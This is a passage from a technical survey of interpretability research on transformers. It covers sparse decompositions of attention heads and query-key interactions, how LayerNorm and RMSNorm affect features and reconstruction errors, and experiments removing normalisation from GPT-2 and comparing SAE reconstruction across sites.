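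*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into low-rank subspaces, some of which are interpretable. These include subspaces that represent categories of meaning and others that represent binding, which is information about what belongs with what.

### Replacing the layer with simpler heads

One can also try to build a new attention layer whose heads are simple enough to understand. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe an attempt at Anthropic. They trained a layer with many heads to reproduce the outputs of an original layer from the same inputs, while penalising each head for complexity. The penalty with the best theoretical properties was

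$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1.$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is the matrix $M$ from above, $W_{OV}$ is the head's combined value and output matrix, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. An example shows why the exponent lies between a half and one. Let $\beta$ be 0.75 and let every singular value be 1. Two unrelated skip-trigrams have a total penalty of 2 in separate heads but $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.83$ in a shared head, so splitting them gives the lower penalty. An induction head that matches either of two tokens and copies either of two others covers four combinations. Its penalty is 2.83 as one head and 4 as four simple heads, so keeping it whole gives the lower penalty.

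The new layer contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Large numbers of heads were hard to train efficiently, and the team had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible designs. They set the approach aside, although they still think it could probably work.

The small replacement heads in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* come from a method called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which builds simplicity into the architecture instead of penalising complexity. Besides writing along a single direction, each head $h$ reads only one number from each source token:

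$$z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\,(w_v^h \cdot a_s), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z^h_t\, w_o^h.$$

The $K$ active heads are those with the largest values, as in a TopK SAE. Training minimises the error in the layer's output, so the heads learn whatever attention patterns help to predict that output. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the original 12, with 64 active per token. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32, with 128 active per token.

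Lorsa simplifies what a head moves much more than where it looks. Accuracy dropped noticeably when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so Lorsa keeps all 64 or 128 dimensions. To save parameters, groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share query and key matrices. For a layer of Pythia, Lorsa therefore has 96 distinct attention patterns for its 6,000 heads. Each group closely resembles an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on what it copies.

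Induction suggests why fewer dimensions aren't enough. Suppose a head should attend from "thank" to a token that follows an earlier "thank", and from "with" to a token that follows an earlier "with". With only one dimension, the match score is one number from the query multiplied by one number from the key. This works for two words if "thank" produces 1 and "with" produces −1 in both the query and the key, because the correct pairs then score 1 and the crossed pairs score −1. But a third word, such as "do", needs query and key numbers of the same sign to match itself, so it also matches tokens that follow one of the other two words. Keeping thousands of words clearly apart takes many more dimensions.

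Explaining a Lorsa head's attention pattern therefore still requires splitting its attention score into features. For the "you" induction head described earlier, the query features indicate that the current token is, for example, "thank". The key features indicate that the token being attended to is "you" and that the token before it was "thank". The output direction alone would show only that the head predicts "you".

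Researchers compared Lorsa heads with SAE features from Pythia-160M using automated interpretability scores. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. This suggests that individual Lorsa heads are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. However, most of the heads were inactive, as with attention SAEs. Lorsa also tends to make its largest errors on the same tokens as those SAEs, and in similar directions. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads whose outputs shape the queries or keys of later heads failed, although ordinary induction depends on such interactions.

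### Query and key features in fixed pairs

After the replacement layer, Jermyn and colleagues studied smaller parts of the problem, including with multitoken transcoders. These learn features together with a mixture of the model's existing attention patterns that carries each feature from one token to another. When every feature was restricted to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This is better evidence for attention head superposition in real language models than the toy examples provide. But a mixture of existing patterns can't explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that attention-output SAEs, which they otherwise found broadly interpretable, can't explain this either.

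They also found signs that attention features extend over several layers. At the same error, a single SAE on the joined value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. A method that explains one layer at a time could therefore split up a single computation.

To explain the patterns themselves, they tried what they call QK diagonalization. Separate encoders turn a head's queries and keys into features $g_i$ and $h_i$, and each query feature interacts only with the key feature of the same number:

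$$\text{score}_{t,s} \approx \sum_i g_i(q_t)\, h_i(k_s).$$

If each query feature is paired with its own key feature, a dictionary of 10,000 features on each side gives 10,000 pairs to examine instead of 100 million. The training loss compares the attention pattern after the softmax with the original and penalises feature activity.

The singular value decomposition already gives an exact score with as many terms as the head has dimensions, so a learned version is worthwhile only if it needs far fewer. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping L0 well below the head's dimension. About a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the score, however many features were available. Most of the other features were dead in experiments with one head, whereas with several heads they were active but their contributions cancelled out.

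The induction features were mostly interpretable. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables within words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that no reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs can reproduce attention patterns, and they moved on to features with several dimensions. Lorsa is less accurate with smaller queries and keys, which also suggests that one-dimensional pairs are not enough.

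### Feature interactions in a particular text

Kamath and colleagues adopted a less ambitious method, which explains a head on one text at a time rather than looking for a small set of feature pairs that explains it on all texts. They train SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, compute all the terms of an attention score, and list them by size. They call the terms QK attributions.

To choose which heads to examine, they calculate how much each head contributes to the link between two features in successive layers. For source feature $j$ at token $s$ and target feature $i$ at token $t$, with a prime marking the later layer, head $h$ contributes

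$$f_j(x_s)\, f'_i(x_t)\,\big(d_i'^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h d_j\big)\, A^h_{t,s}.$$

They had also tried attention-output SAEs and multitoken transcoders for this purpose, but with both, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the results. Residual stream SAEs avoid most of that build-up, but the links through MLPs are then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the text being analysed.

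In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the text combine two of the possible rules, attending to names in general and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt", because query-side features for first names match key-side features for titles. This gives the "Sally" token the information that it is an aunt's name.

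Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of only the important heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, probably because later heads otherwise make up for the missing attention.

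When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", two separate feature matches direct attention from the final "Mary" to "Sue". Features for "Mary" match features for a token that follows "Mary", and features for an aunt's name match each other. The cross terms between these matches are weak, so even in this short text, one attention score has two independent causes.

The clearest example of what output features can miss is a pair of questions about bananas. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on features at the "banana" token, but the differences between those features don't explain why the answers differ. The answers differ because different heads carry the information. A yellow query and a banana key raise the score in one group of heads and lower it in another, and a red query does the reverse.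 When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention moved from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

Features don't yet fully explain where a head looks. In a multiple-choice example, the heads attend to the option that carries "correct answer" features, but errors in the SAEs hide how the model worked out which option is correct. The list of terms explains a token's score but not why other tokens scored lower, and people still have to search for important negative terms by hand. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query-key match depending on the distance between two tokens, and the features in the residual stream don't account for this effect. It could matter even for "Aunt Sally" if the text mentioned several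 aunts and the model had to choose the most recent.

### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, which developed Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders to replace both the attention layers and the MLPs, and calls the result a complete replacement model. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool for tracing computations in Qwen3-1.7B with such a model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers Lorsa layers with about 16,000 heads, 64 of them active per token. For each active head, it lists the query and key features that contributed most to the attention score, separately and in pairs. This combines the two halves of the explanation, but the announcement doesn't include measurements of how closely the replacement matches the original model.

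*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports such measurements. Each replacement layer has an average error below 30% of the average length of the original output and explains more than 60% of its variance. Lorsa does worst in the middle layers. The two figures are compatible because a large constant part adds to an output's length but not to its variance. For example, if the constant part has length 3 and the rest has variance 1, a mean squared error of 0.4 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, but the error is only about 20% of the output's length. The figures describe single layers, so they don't show how far the whole model drifts when every layer is replaced.

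The replacement score is a suitable measure for the whole model. It is the share of influence from the input tokens to the prediction that passes only through features, never through an error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies it to models in which only the MLPs have been replaced, which is still the usual form of circuit tracing in November 2026. The score depends partly on how many features are active. A JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the four designs tested but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 features per token while the best design used 360. A fair comparison between a complete replacement model and an MLP-only one would have to account for the number of active features.

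Training the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens also reduces the number of attention scores that need explaining. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with GPT-2. To cover 90% of the attribution for a prediction, the sparser model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. In one example, five heads did what had taken more than forty in the original. However, each remaining score is still a sum over many feature pairs. The explanation also applies to the retrained model, which may compute its answers differently from the original.

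## What does normalisation do to a vector and the features in it?

Tracing an attention score back to features of the residual stream requires accounting for the normalisation layer before the heads. This layer divides the vector by a number computed from the whole vector, so each feature affects the scale at which all the others reach the heads. The layer also removes some reconstruction errors and passes others on.

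### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Before gain and shift, LayerNorm has two steps. It subtracts the mean, which *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes as a projection onto the hyperplane of vectors whose coordinates add up to zero. It then scales the result to length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. RMSNorm has only the second step. If $Px$ stands for $x$ with its mean subtracted, and one ignores the tiny constant $\epsilon$, the two functions are

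$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \sqrt{n}\,\frac{Px}{\lVert Px \rVert} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \sqrt{n}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

Without its learned gain and shift, LayerNorm turns (4, 2, 0, 2), (8, 4, 0, 4) and (104, 102, 100, 102) all into (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), because it discards both the mean and the length. RMSNorm discards only the length. LayerNorm therefore removes a feature that adds the same amount to every coordinate, while RMSNorm keeps it.

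Before the gain is applied, all outputs lie on a sphere. The gain then multiplies each coordinate $i$ by its own factor $\gamma_i$. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that RMSNorm's outputs therefore lie on an ellipsoid that extends $\sqrt{n}\,|\gamma_i|$ along coordinate $i$. With two coordinates and gains of 2 and 1, a circle of radius 1.41 becomes an ellipse that reaches 2.83 along one axis and 1.41 along the other. The outputs all have the same length only if all gains have the same absolute value. This is usually true at the start of training, because gains are usually initialised to one, but generally not at the end. LayerNorm's outputs lie where such an ellipsoid meets a hyperplane, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) explains, and the shift $\beta$ then moves them all by the same vector.

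The gain also changes the angles between features. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but gains of 2 and 1 turn them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The model can compensate in the next matrix, but an SAE trained on the normalisation output minimises squared error in the stretched coordinates, so it prioritises differences along coordinates with a large gain. The output matrix $W_O$ has a similar effect on attention SAEs.

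### Why features don't pass through separately

RMSNorm without gain turns (3, 4, 0, 0), which has length 5, into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If another feature adds 12 to the third coordinate, the length becomes 13 and the output is (0.46, 0.62, 1.85, 0). The first two outputs shrink to 5/13 of their previous values, although their inputs did not change.

Normalising the two parts separately and adding the results would give (1.2, 1.6, 2, 0) instead. Features that add up in the residual stream therefore don't pass through normalisation one by one. If an SAE writes the residual stream as $x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$, then

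$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert x \rVert}\Big(\gamma \odot b + \sum_i f_i\,(\gamma \odot d_i) + \gamma \odot e\Big).$$

The same features are active after normalisation, and only the gain changes their directions. But normalisation also scales all their values by a common factor that differs from token to token. A feature with the value 6 contributes six times as much to the normalised vector at a token whose residual stream vector has length 10 as at one where it has length 60. An SAE on the normalisation output therefore measures how much of a feature is present relative to everything else in the vector, rather than the absolute amount that an SAE on the residual stream measures.

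A threshold on the normalisation output therefore selects different tokens than the same threshold in the residual stream, even for two features with corresponding directions. The constant $b$ also contributes a varying amount after normalisation, so an SAE trained there may need a feature to represent that variation. How much these effects matter depends on how widely the lengths vary, and we can't predict from the equation alone which site an SAE will reconstruct better.

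### Interference between subspaces

The common factor can also affect attention. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, consider heads that need only one kind of information, such as a head that finds the previous token from positions alone. They call the part of the vector that holds such information a semantic subspace. A head's query and key matrices can ignore the other subspaces, but they act after the division. For a vector made up of a position, a token type and the previous token's type, what the head can read about position is

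$$\frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{\lVert x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev}} \rVert}.$$

In the example above, suppose the first two coordinates hold the position and the third holds the token type. The head reads the right position whether the type is 0 or 12, but at 5/13 of the strength when it is 12. If the type were always 12 or −12, that coordinate would contribute a constant length, and the head could rely on a fixed scale. Menary and colleagues prove more generally that, with normalisation before attention, subspaces are fully independent only if they are all perpendicular to each other and each is a sphere, meaning that its part of the vector always has the same length. Fixing these lengths uses up one degree of freedom per subspace, so the vector can hold less information.

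Changing a vector's length can change which token a head attends to. If two keys give scores of 10 and 9.5, shortening the first key by 10% and lengthening the second by 10% gives 9 and 10.45, so the second token now has the higher score. Menary and colleagues trained models to add numbers, then changed the lengths of queries, keys and values by up to 10%. Sparse attention switched to a different token about 1% of the time.

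That experiment measures how sensitive attention is to interference, not how much interference occurs. Menary and colleagues expect a fully trained model to have learned to manage interference on familiar inputs, so problems would mostly appear on unfamiliar ones. But they also tested an alternative that avoids the constraint on subspaces by normalising queries, keys and values after the matrices. It performed worse on inputs unlike the training data, so independent subspaces can't be the only thing that matters for generalisation.

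### Errors before and after normalisation

When researchers insert an SAE's reconstruction into the model, the effect of its error depends on whether they insert it before or after normalisation. The results here are derived from the equations for an idealised layer, not measured in a trained model.

Let a reconstruction before RMSNorm be $x + e$, and split the error into a part along the vector and a part at right angles to it, $e = \alpha x + e_\perp$. For a small error, the length of $x + e$ is approximately $(1 + \alpha)\lVert x \rVert$, because the perpendicular part contributes only through its square. Without gain, this gives

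$$\sqrt{n}\,\frac{(1+\alpha)\,x + e_\perp}{(1+\alpha)\,\lVert x \rVert} \;\approx\; \sqrt{n}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert x \rVert}\, e_\perp .$$

RMSNorm removes the part of a small error that lies along the vector and scales the rest by $\sqrt{n}$ divided by the vector's length. It then multiplies each coordinate by its gain. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean, so it also removes any error that shifts all coordinates equally.

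If the vector is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the error is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), the output is still exactly (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). An error of the same size in the third coordinate changes the output to (1.18, 1.57, 0.39, 0). If the vector were ten times as long, that error would add 0.04 to the third coordinate of the output. Reconstruction errors of the same size can therefore change the output by very different amounts at different tokens.

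How much normalisation reduces a reconstruction error depends on the error's direction. In 4,096 dimensions, an error in a random direction has only about 1/4,096 of its squared length along the vector, so normalisation removes almost none of it. But shrinkage from an L1 penalty makes the whole reconstruction too short, which the next normalisation can largely correct.

Normalisation can't correct a large error in direction, and may increase the squared error. Suppose an SAE reconstructs (5, 0) as (4, 2), a squared error of 5. By the formula for small errors, normalisation would remove the part of the error along the vector, leaving a squared error of 4. But scaling (4, 2) to length 5 gives (4.47, 2.24), whose squared error is 5.28, because lengthening the vector also lengthens the part that points the wrong way.

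Even pure shrinkage does some harm in the residual stream. If $0.9x$ replaces $x$, the next sublayer receives the same normalised input and produces the same output $m$. The stream then contains $0.9x + m$ instead of $x + m$, so $m$ has about 11% more weight relative to $x$.

An error made after normalisation goes straight into the next matrices. If an SAE on the normalisation output returns vectors with the right direction but 0.9 of the right length, each query and key also shrinks to 0.9 of its length, assuming there are no biases. Every attention score is then multiplied by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. For two tokens whose scores differ by 4, the difference falls to 3.24, and the attention on the lower-scoring token roughly doubles, from 1.8% to 3.8%. The value vectors shrink to 0.9 of their length as well. A model that normalises queries and keys a second time would undo the change in the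 scores, but not the change in the value vectors.

In the MLP, biases can amplify the effect of the same shrinkage. A neuron that receives 2 from its input and has a bias of −1.9 has an activation of 0.1. If the input shrinks by a tenth, the sum becomes −0.1 and a ReLU turns the neuron off. The SAEs on Gemma 2's MLP outputs are an intermediate case, because they reconstruct a normalisation output but their errors enter the residual stream. The next normalisation can still remove the part of an error that lies along the full residual stream vector.

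### Freezing the scale

To follow features through normalisation, researchers usually freeze the scale at its value on the text in question, as in recursive direct feature attribution. Subtracting the mean is already linear and can stay as it is. *DifFRACT* (2026), a circuit-tracing method for diffusion models, accordingly recomputes the mean every time and stores only the inverse of the denominator:

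$$\mathrm{FrozenNorm}(x) = (x - \mu) \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{stored}} + \epsilon}}.$$

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* replaces the MLPs with transcoders and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which makes each feature's direct effect on another linear. The result matches the model exactly on the original text once the reconstruction errors are added back, but this match isn't guaranteed on other text, or on the same text after an intervention.

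With a frozen scale, removing the 12 from (3, 4, 12, 0) leaves the first two outputs at 0.46 and 0.62, but in the real layer they rise to 1.2 and 1.6. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as competition between components, in which removing one amplifies the others. This is a form of self-repair, since the remaining components can make up for part of the loss. According to the paper, ordinary gradients include this compensation and therefore underestimate the component's importance. The paper freezes the scale to measure the component's direct contribution at the scale the model used. Predicting what would happen without the component requires letting the scale change.

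Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much the two answers differ at the final normalisation of GPT-2 Small. They calculated each attention head's contribution to the correct token's logit with a frozen scale, then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and let LayerNorm recompute the scale. Over 1,000 sequences, the average difference between the two results was 49% of the average size of the real effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%).

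A small change in scale can cause an error this large. Suppose a head contributes 0.3 to a logit and everything else contributes 10. If removing the head makes the rest 1% larger, the logit falls from 10.3 to 10.1. The real effect is 0.2, but the estimate with the scale frozen is 0.3.

The error from freezing the scale doesn't go away for small components such as single SAE features. Normalisation removes the part of a small change that lies along the vector, whereas a frozen scale keeps that part in proportion to the change. The relative error therefore depends on the feature's direction and need not shrink with its size. Frozen-scale estimates work best for comparing contributions to the same token, because those contributions all share one scale factor. They are less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a feature.

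### Normalising each feature alone

A second approximation uses no input text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* computes how a feature would act as a query or key by applying the next attention layer's normalisation to the feature's decoder direction alone, then multiplying by the query or key matrix. The same method with the final normalisation gives the tokens a feature promotes.

Without gain, this method gives every direction length $\sqrt{n}$, no matter how active the feature is or what else the vector contains. In the running example, the feature (3, 4, 0, 0) always becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), although the heads receive it at 5/13 of that strength when the 12 is present. The method can therefore identify which features a head is sensitive to, but not how strong their effect will be in a particular text.

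The paper acknowledges that this is an approximation and argues that only the ranking of features matters for its conclusions. It compares rankings with and without the separate normalisation for 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B. The average rank correlations range across layers from 0.90 to 0.99 for queries and from 0.88 to 0.98 for keys. The comparison shows that normalising each feature alone changes the ranking little, but not that the ranking is right, because neither ranking uses the normalisation that occurs in real text.

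Interventions provide a better test, because the model then applies its real normalisation. The paper selects features that the scores identify as influential queries or keys for a particular head, and removes them one at a time on the text where each is most active. As a control, it removes another feature that is active at the same token and has a decoder direction of similar length, but that the scores don't identify as influential. Removing the selected feature changed the head's attention more than removing the control in 93% to 100% of pairs for queries and 88% to 98% for keys, depending on the model and layer. The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is harder to interpret because the selected feature was at its peak while the control only had to be active, so the experiment may have removed a larger vector for the selected feature.

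### Fine-tuning normalisation out of GPT-2

One can also change the model to avoid needing an approximation. Neighbouring matrices can absorb the subtraction of the mean, the gain and the shift, which leaves the division as the only nonlinear step. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) replaces the divisor in GPT-2 Small with a constant, the average standard deviation over a sample of tokens.

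Doing this in all 25 normalisation layers at once damaged the model irreparably. Heimersheim therefore replaced one layer at a time and fine-tuned after each step until the loss recovered. The normalisation before attention needed one replacement for the queries and keys and another for the values, which were more sensitive. The first token of a text and the end-of-text token had much larger standard deviations than other tokens, so Heimersheim initially gave them a separate constant. The whole process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

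The best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, the data used for fine-tuning, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the losses were 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is equivalent to reducing the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

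Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty on differences between tokens' standard deviations. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead gradually replaced normalisation with a fixed scaling in all the chosen layers at the same time. The table shows the loss on OpenWebText after fine-tuning.

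| GPT-2 model | LayerNorm kept | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | Only the final one kept (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0685 | 3.0584 |
| Medium | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7715 | 2.7550 |
| Large | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6230 | 2.6277 |
| XL | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5305 | 2.5144 |

Removing normalisation layers increases the loss only slightly at every model size. The increase doesn't grow steadily with size, although four models from one family are too few to extrapolate from with confidence. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that removing all 25 normalisation layers from a GPT-2-sized model raised the loss by only 0.0087. That model uses sparsemax, a variant of softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention.

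The final normalisation has a distinct role because it stops the length of the last residual vector from affecting the loss. Kanavalau and colleagues derive this role from the same property that removes errors along the vector. Without the final normalisation, a longer vector produces larger logits. If the correct token's logit is 2 higher than that of its only rival, the loss is 0.13, and doubling the vector's length lowers it to 0.02 even though the vector carries no better information. Training therefore increases the length. Kanavalau and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that ties the length to a fixed target, whereas the penalty used by Baroni and colleagues only compares tokens with each other.

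### What removal shows about models that keep normalisation

In the first version of their paper, Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the workshop version a few months later, they say only that it isn't essential for comparable performance. The evidence supports the second wording, because LayerNorm may have had a substantial role that fine-tuning replaced.

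LayerNorm does help control how confident the original models' predictions are. GPT-2 has neurons in its last MLP that write strongly to the residual stream but change all logits by about the same amount, which by itself leaves the probabilities unchanged. But they also lengthen the vector, as the 12 did in the example, so the final normalisation shrinks the differences between the logits. Replacing the activity of each of the top three such neurons with its average raised the loss of GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm.

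The modified models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The loss of the confidence neurons may partly explain this, but Baroni and colleagues suspect that other layers also work less well on inputs of varying size. An attribution method that freezes the scale would miss most of what the confidence neurons do, since they act by changing the scale.

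Normalisation may also protect a model from unusual inputs. The XL model of Baroni and colleagues had an average loss of 130 on the Pile. Its median loss was close to normal, at 1.09 compared with 1.01 for the original model, so a handful of sequences caused nearly all of the damage. The average fell to a normal 2.40 on a version of the Pile without tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. Removing normalisation doesn't always cause this failure, since the XL model from which Kanavalau and colleagues had removed all normalisation had an average loss of 2.65 on the full Pile. But they note that nobody had yet tested their method with the large outliers seen in modern language models.

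Heimersheim takes the small loss as a sign that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. This doesn't fully follow, because the two procedures freeze the scale at different values. Circuit tracing stores the correct scale for each token and reproduces the model's output on that text, while removal uses one constant for all tokens and works only after retraining. Baroni and colleagues' 49% error shows that even the correct stored scale can give a misleading estimate of the effect of removing a component.

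In a model without normalisation, that error is zero, and a residual stream feature contributes to the next layer's queries, keys and values independently of the other features. This makes such models useful for studying how features combine. But removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations between two texts. Other nonlinearities, such as the softmax and the MLPs, are a more likely cause of the method's errors than LayerNorm, which researchers had often blamed.

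Features found in a model with LayerNorm removed may not carry over to the original. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is normally almost ten times as long as the others. Removing LayerNorm brought its length close to theirs, and the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. Heimersheim leaves open whether the modified model is faithful enough to the original for findings to transfer, and proposes it mainly as a language model worth understanding in its own right.

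## How does reconstruction differ between normalisation outputs and other sites?

The equations for normalisation show which errors it removes, but how accurately an SAE can reconstruct its output has to be measured. Few direct measurements on a model's own LayerNorm or RMSNorm have been published, and the best documented is on a model of birdsong. The large SAE suites for Gemma and Llama allow broader comparisons between sites, but none compares the same vector before and after normalisation.

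### An outlier coordinate in Bird-MAE

Bird-MAE is a transformer trained on bird recordings. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports that about 80% of the features in TopK SAEs on its residual stream were dead from the start of training. It traces this to an outlier found by comparing 300,000 activation vectors from layer 14 with the same number from DINOv3, an image model with well-behaved activations. One of Bird-MAE's 1,024 coordinates, number 296, had values between about 2,550 and 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The outlier came from the first MLP, whose last matrix has unusually large weights for that coordinate, and no later layer reduced it.

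Recording activations after the LayerNorm in front of the MLP removed the outlier, and training then worked normally. OSU NLP Group reports no L0, reconstruction error or effect on the model's loss, so the case is evidence about dead features but not about how well an SAE can reconstruct a normalisation output.

Simon and colleagues' work on large means suggests that the features died because, on every input, the outlier keeps some features' scores far below zero and makes TopK select the same few others. Dead features can revive if the SAE's bias learns the mean, but Simon and colleagues found that this happens far too slowly when the mean is very large compared with the variation. With identical settings, the share of dead features ranged from almost none on GPT-2 to over 70% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure.

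Dividing by the standard deviation makes an outlier almost constant but doesn't remove it. Suppose coordinate 296 holds the outlier, and the other 1,023 coordinates average zero and typically vary by 5. Before the gain, LayerNorm turns a value of 2,550 in coordinate 296 into 31.92 and a value of 4,625 into 31.97. In these two cases, the other coordinates then vary by only about 0.06 and 0.03, so the outlier is still hundreds of times larger. The learned gain suppresses it. OSU NLP Group found that the gain is close to zero for this coordinate, although the write-up doesn't show that analysis.

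Whether recording after LayerNorm helps therefore depends on the gains the model has learned. If the gain on the outlier coordinate is ordinary, the problem could remain. OSU NLP Group also didn't try initialising the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations, which might have fixed the dead features without changing the recording site.

### Normalisation by the researchers

In many other studies that describe their SAE inputs as normalised, the researchers normalised the activations themselves. This can look similar to using the output of the model's normalisation layer, but it gives a different vector.

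Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each residual stream vector's coordinates and scale the result to length one, both before encoding and when they calculate the reconstruction error. Apart from the overall scale, this is LayerNorm without gain or shift. Their results for GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 therefore describe how well an SAE reconstructs the direction of the centred vector, not its length. These results are closer to results on a normalisation output than the name "residual stream SAE" suggests, but they don't include the gain, which mattered most in Bird-MAE.

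*Beyond Task Success* (2026) does much the same with models that control robots, except that it first subtracts a vector the SAE has learned. The model's own normalisation doesn't subtract this vector, so even the directions can differ from those the next layer receives. In *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct the normalised hidden states of a transformer that models the course of patients' diseases. The features don't contain each input's original scale, which is needed to recover the raw state, so anyone who inserts such a reconstruction into the model has to supply the scale for every token. The SAE isn't penalised for being unable to represent it.

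Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one constant, because typical activation lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, which would otherwise change the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Unlike normalising each vector separately, this preserves the vectors' relative lengths, and it has no effect on FVU.

### Results by site in Gemma and Llama

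The MLP SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 reconstruct the output of the RMSNorm that follows each MLP, whereas their attention SAEs reconstruct activations from before the RMSNorm that follows attention. The MLP SAEs cover all 26 layers of the 2B model and all 42 layers of the 9B model at two dictionary sizes each, which makes 136 SAEs, not counting the different sparsity levels.

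At equal L0, FVU was roughly the same for the residual stream, attention and MLP SAEs, but the increase in the model's loss was consistently larger for the residual stream. The MLP site, the only one of the three that is a normalisation output, therefore doesn't stand out as especially easy or hard to reconstruct. This comparison can't show whether normalisation itself made reconstruction easier or harder, because the MLP site also differs from the other two in what it contains, and Lieberum and colleagues trained no SAEs on the MLP output before its RMSNorm.

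Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, it starts near zero at all three sites and rises quickly over the first few tokens. For attention, it keeps rising until about the hundredth token and then stays flat. For the MLP, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more as more text becomes available, while MLPs mostly process short phrases. Because these are squared errors, changes in vector length could also contribute to the curves. The RMSNorm applied to the MLP outputs largely rules this out for the MLP, but not for the other two sites.

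McDougall and colleagues, whose MLP SAEs also reconstruct the output of the closing RMSNorm, report the same pattern for the Gemma 3 models, with similar FVU across sites and a larger loss increase for the residual stream. However, the plot they refer to shows only residual stream SAEs from the 1B model.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B, which does not normalise its sublayers' outputs, so none of the SAEs reconstructs a normalisation output. The table gives approximate ranges across the model's 32 layers for dictionaries of about 32,000 features, based on plots that include both TopK and ReLU versions. The TopK versions have about 50 active features per token.

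| Site | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.6–0.9 | 0.05–2 |
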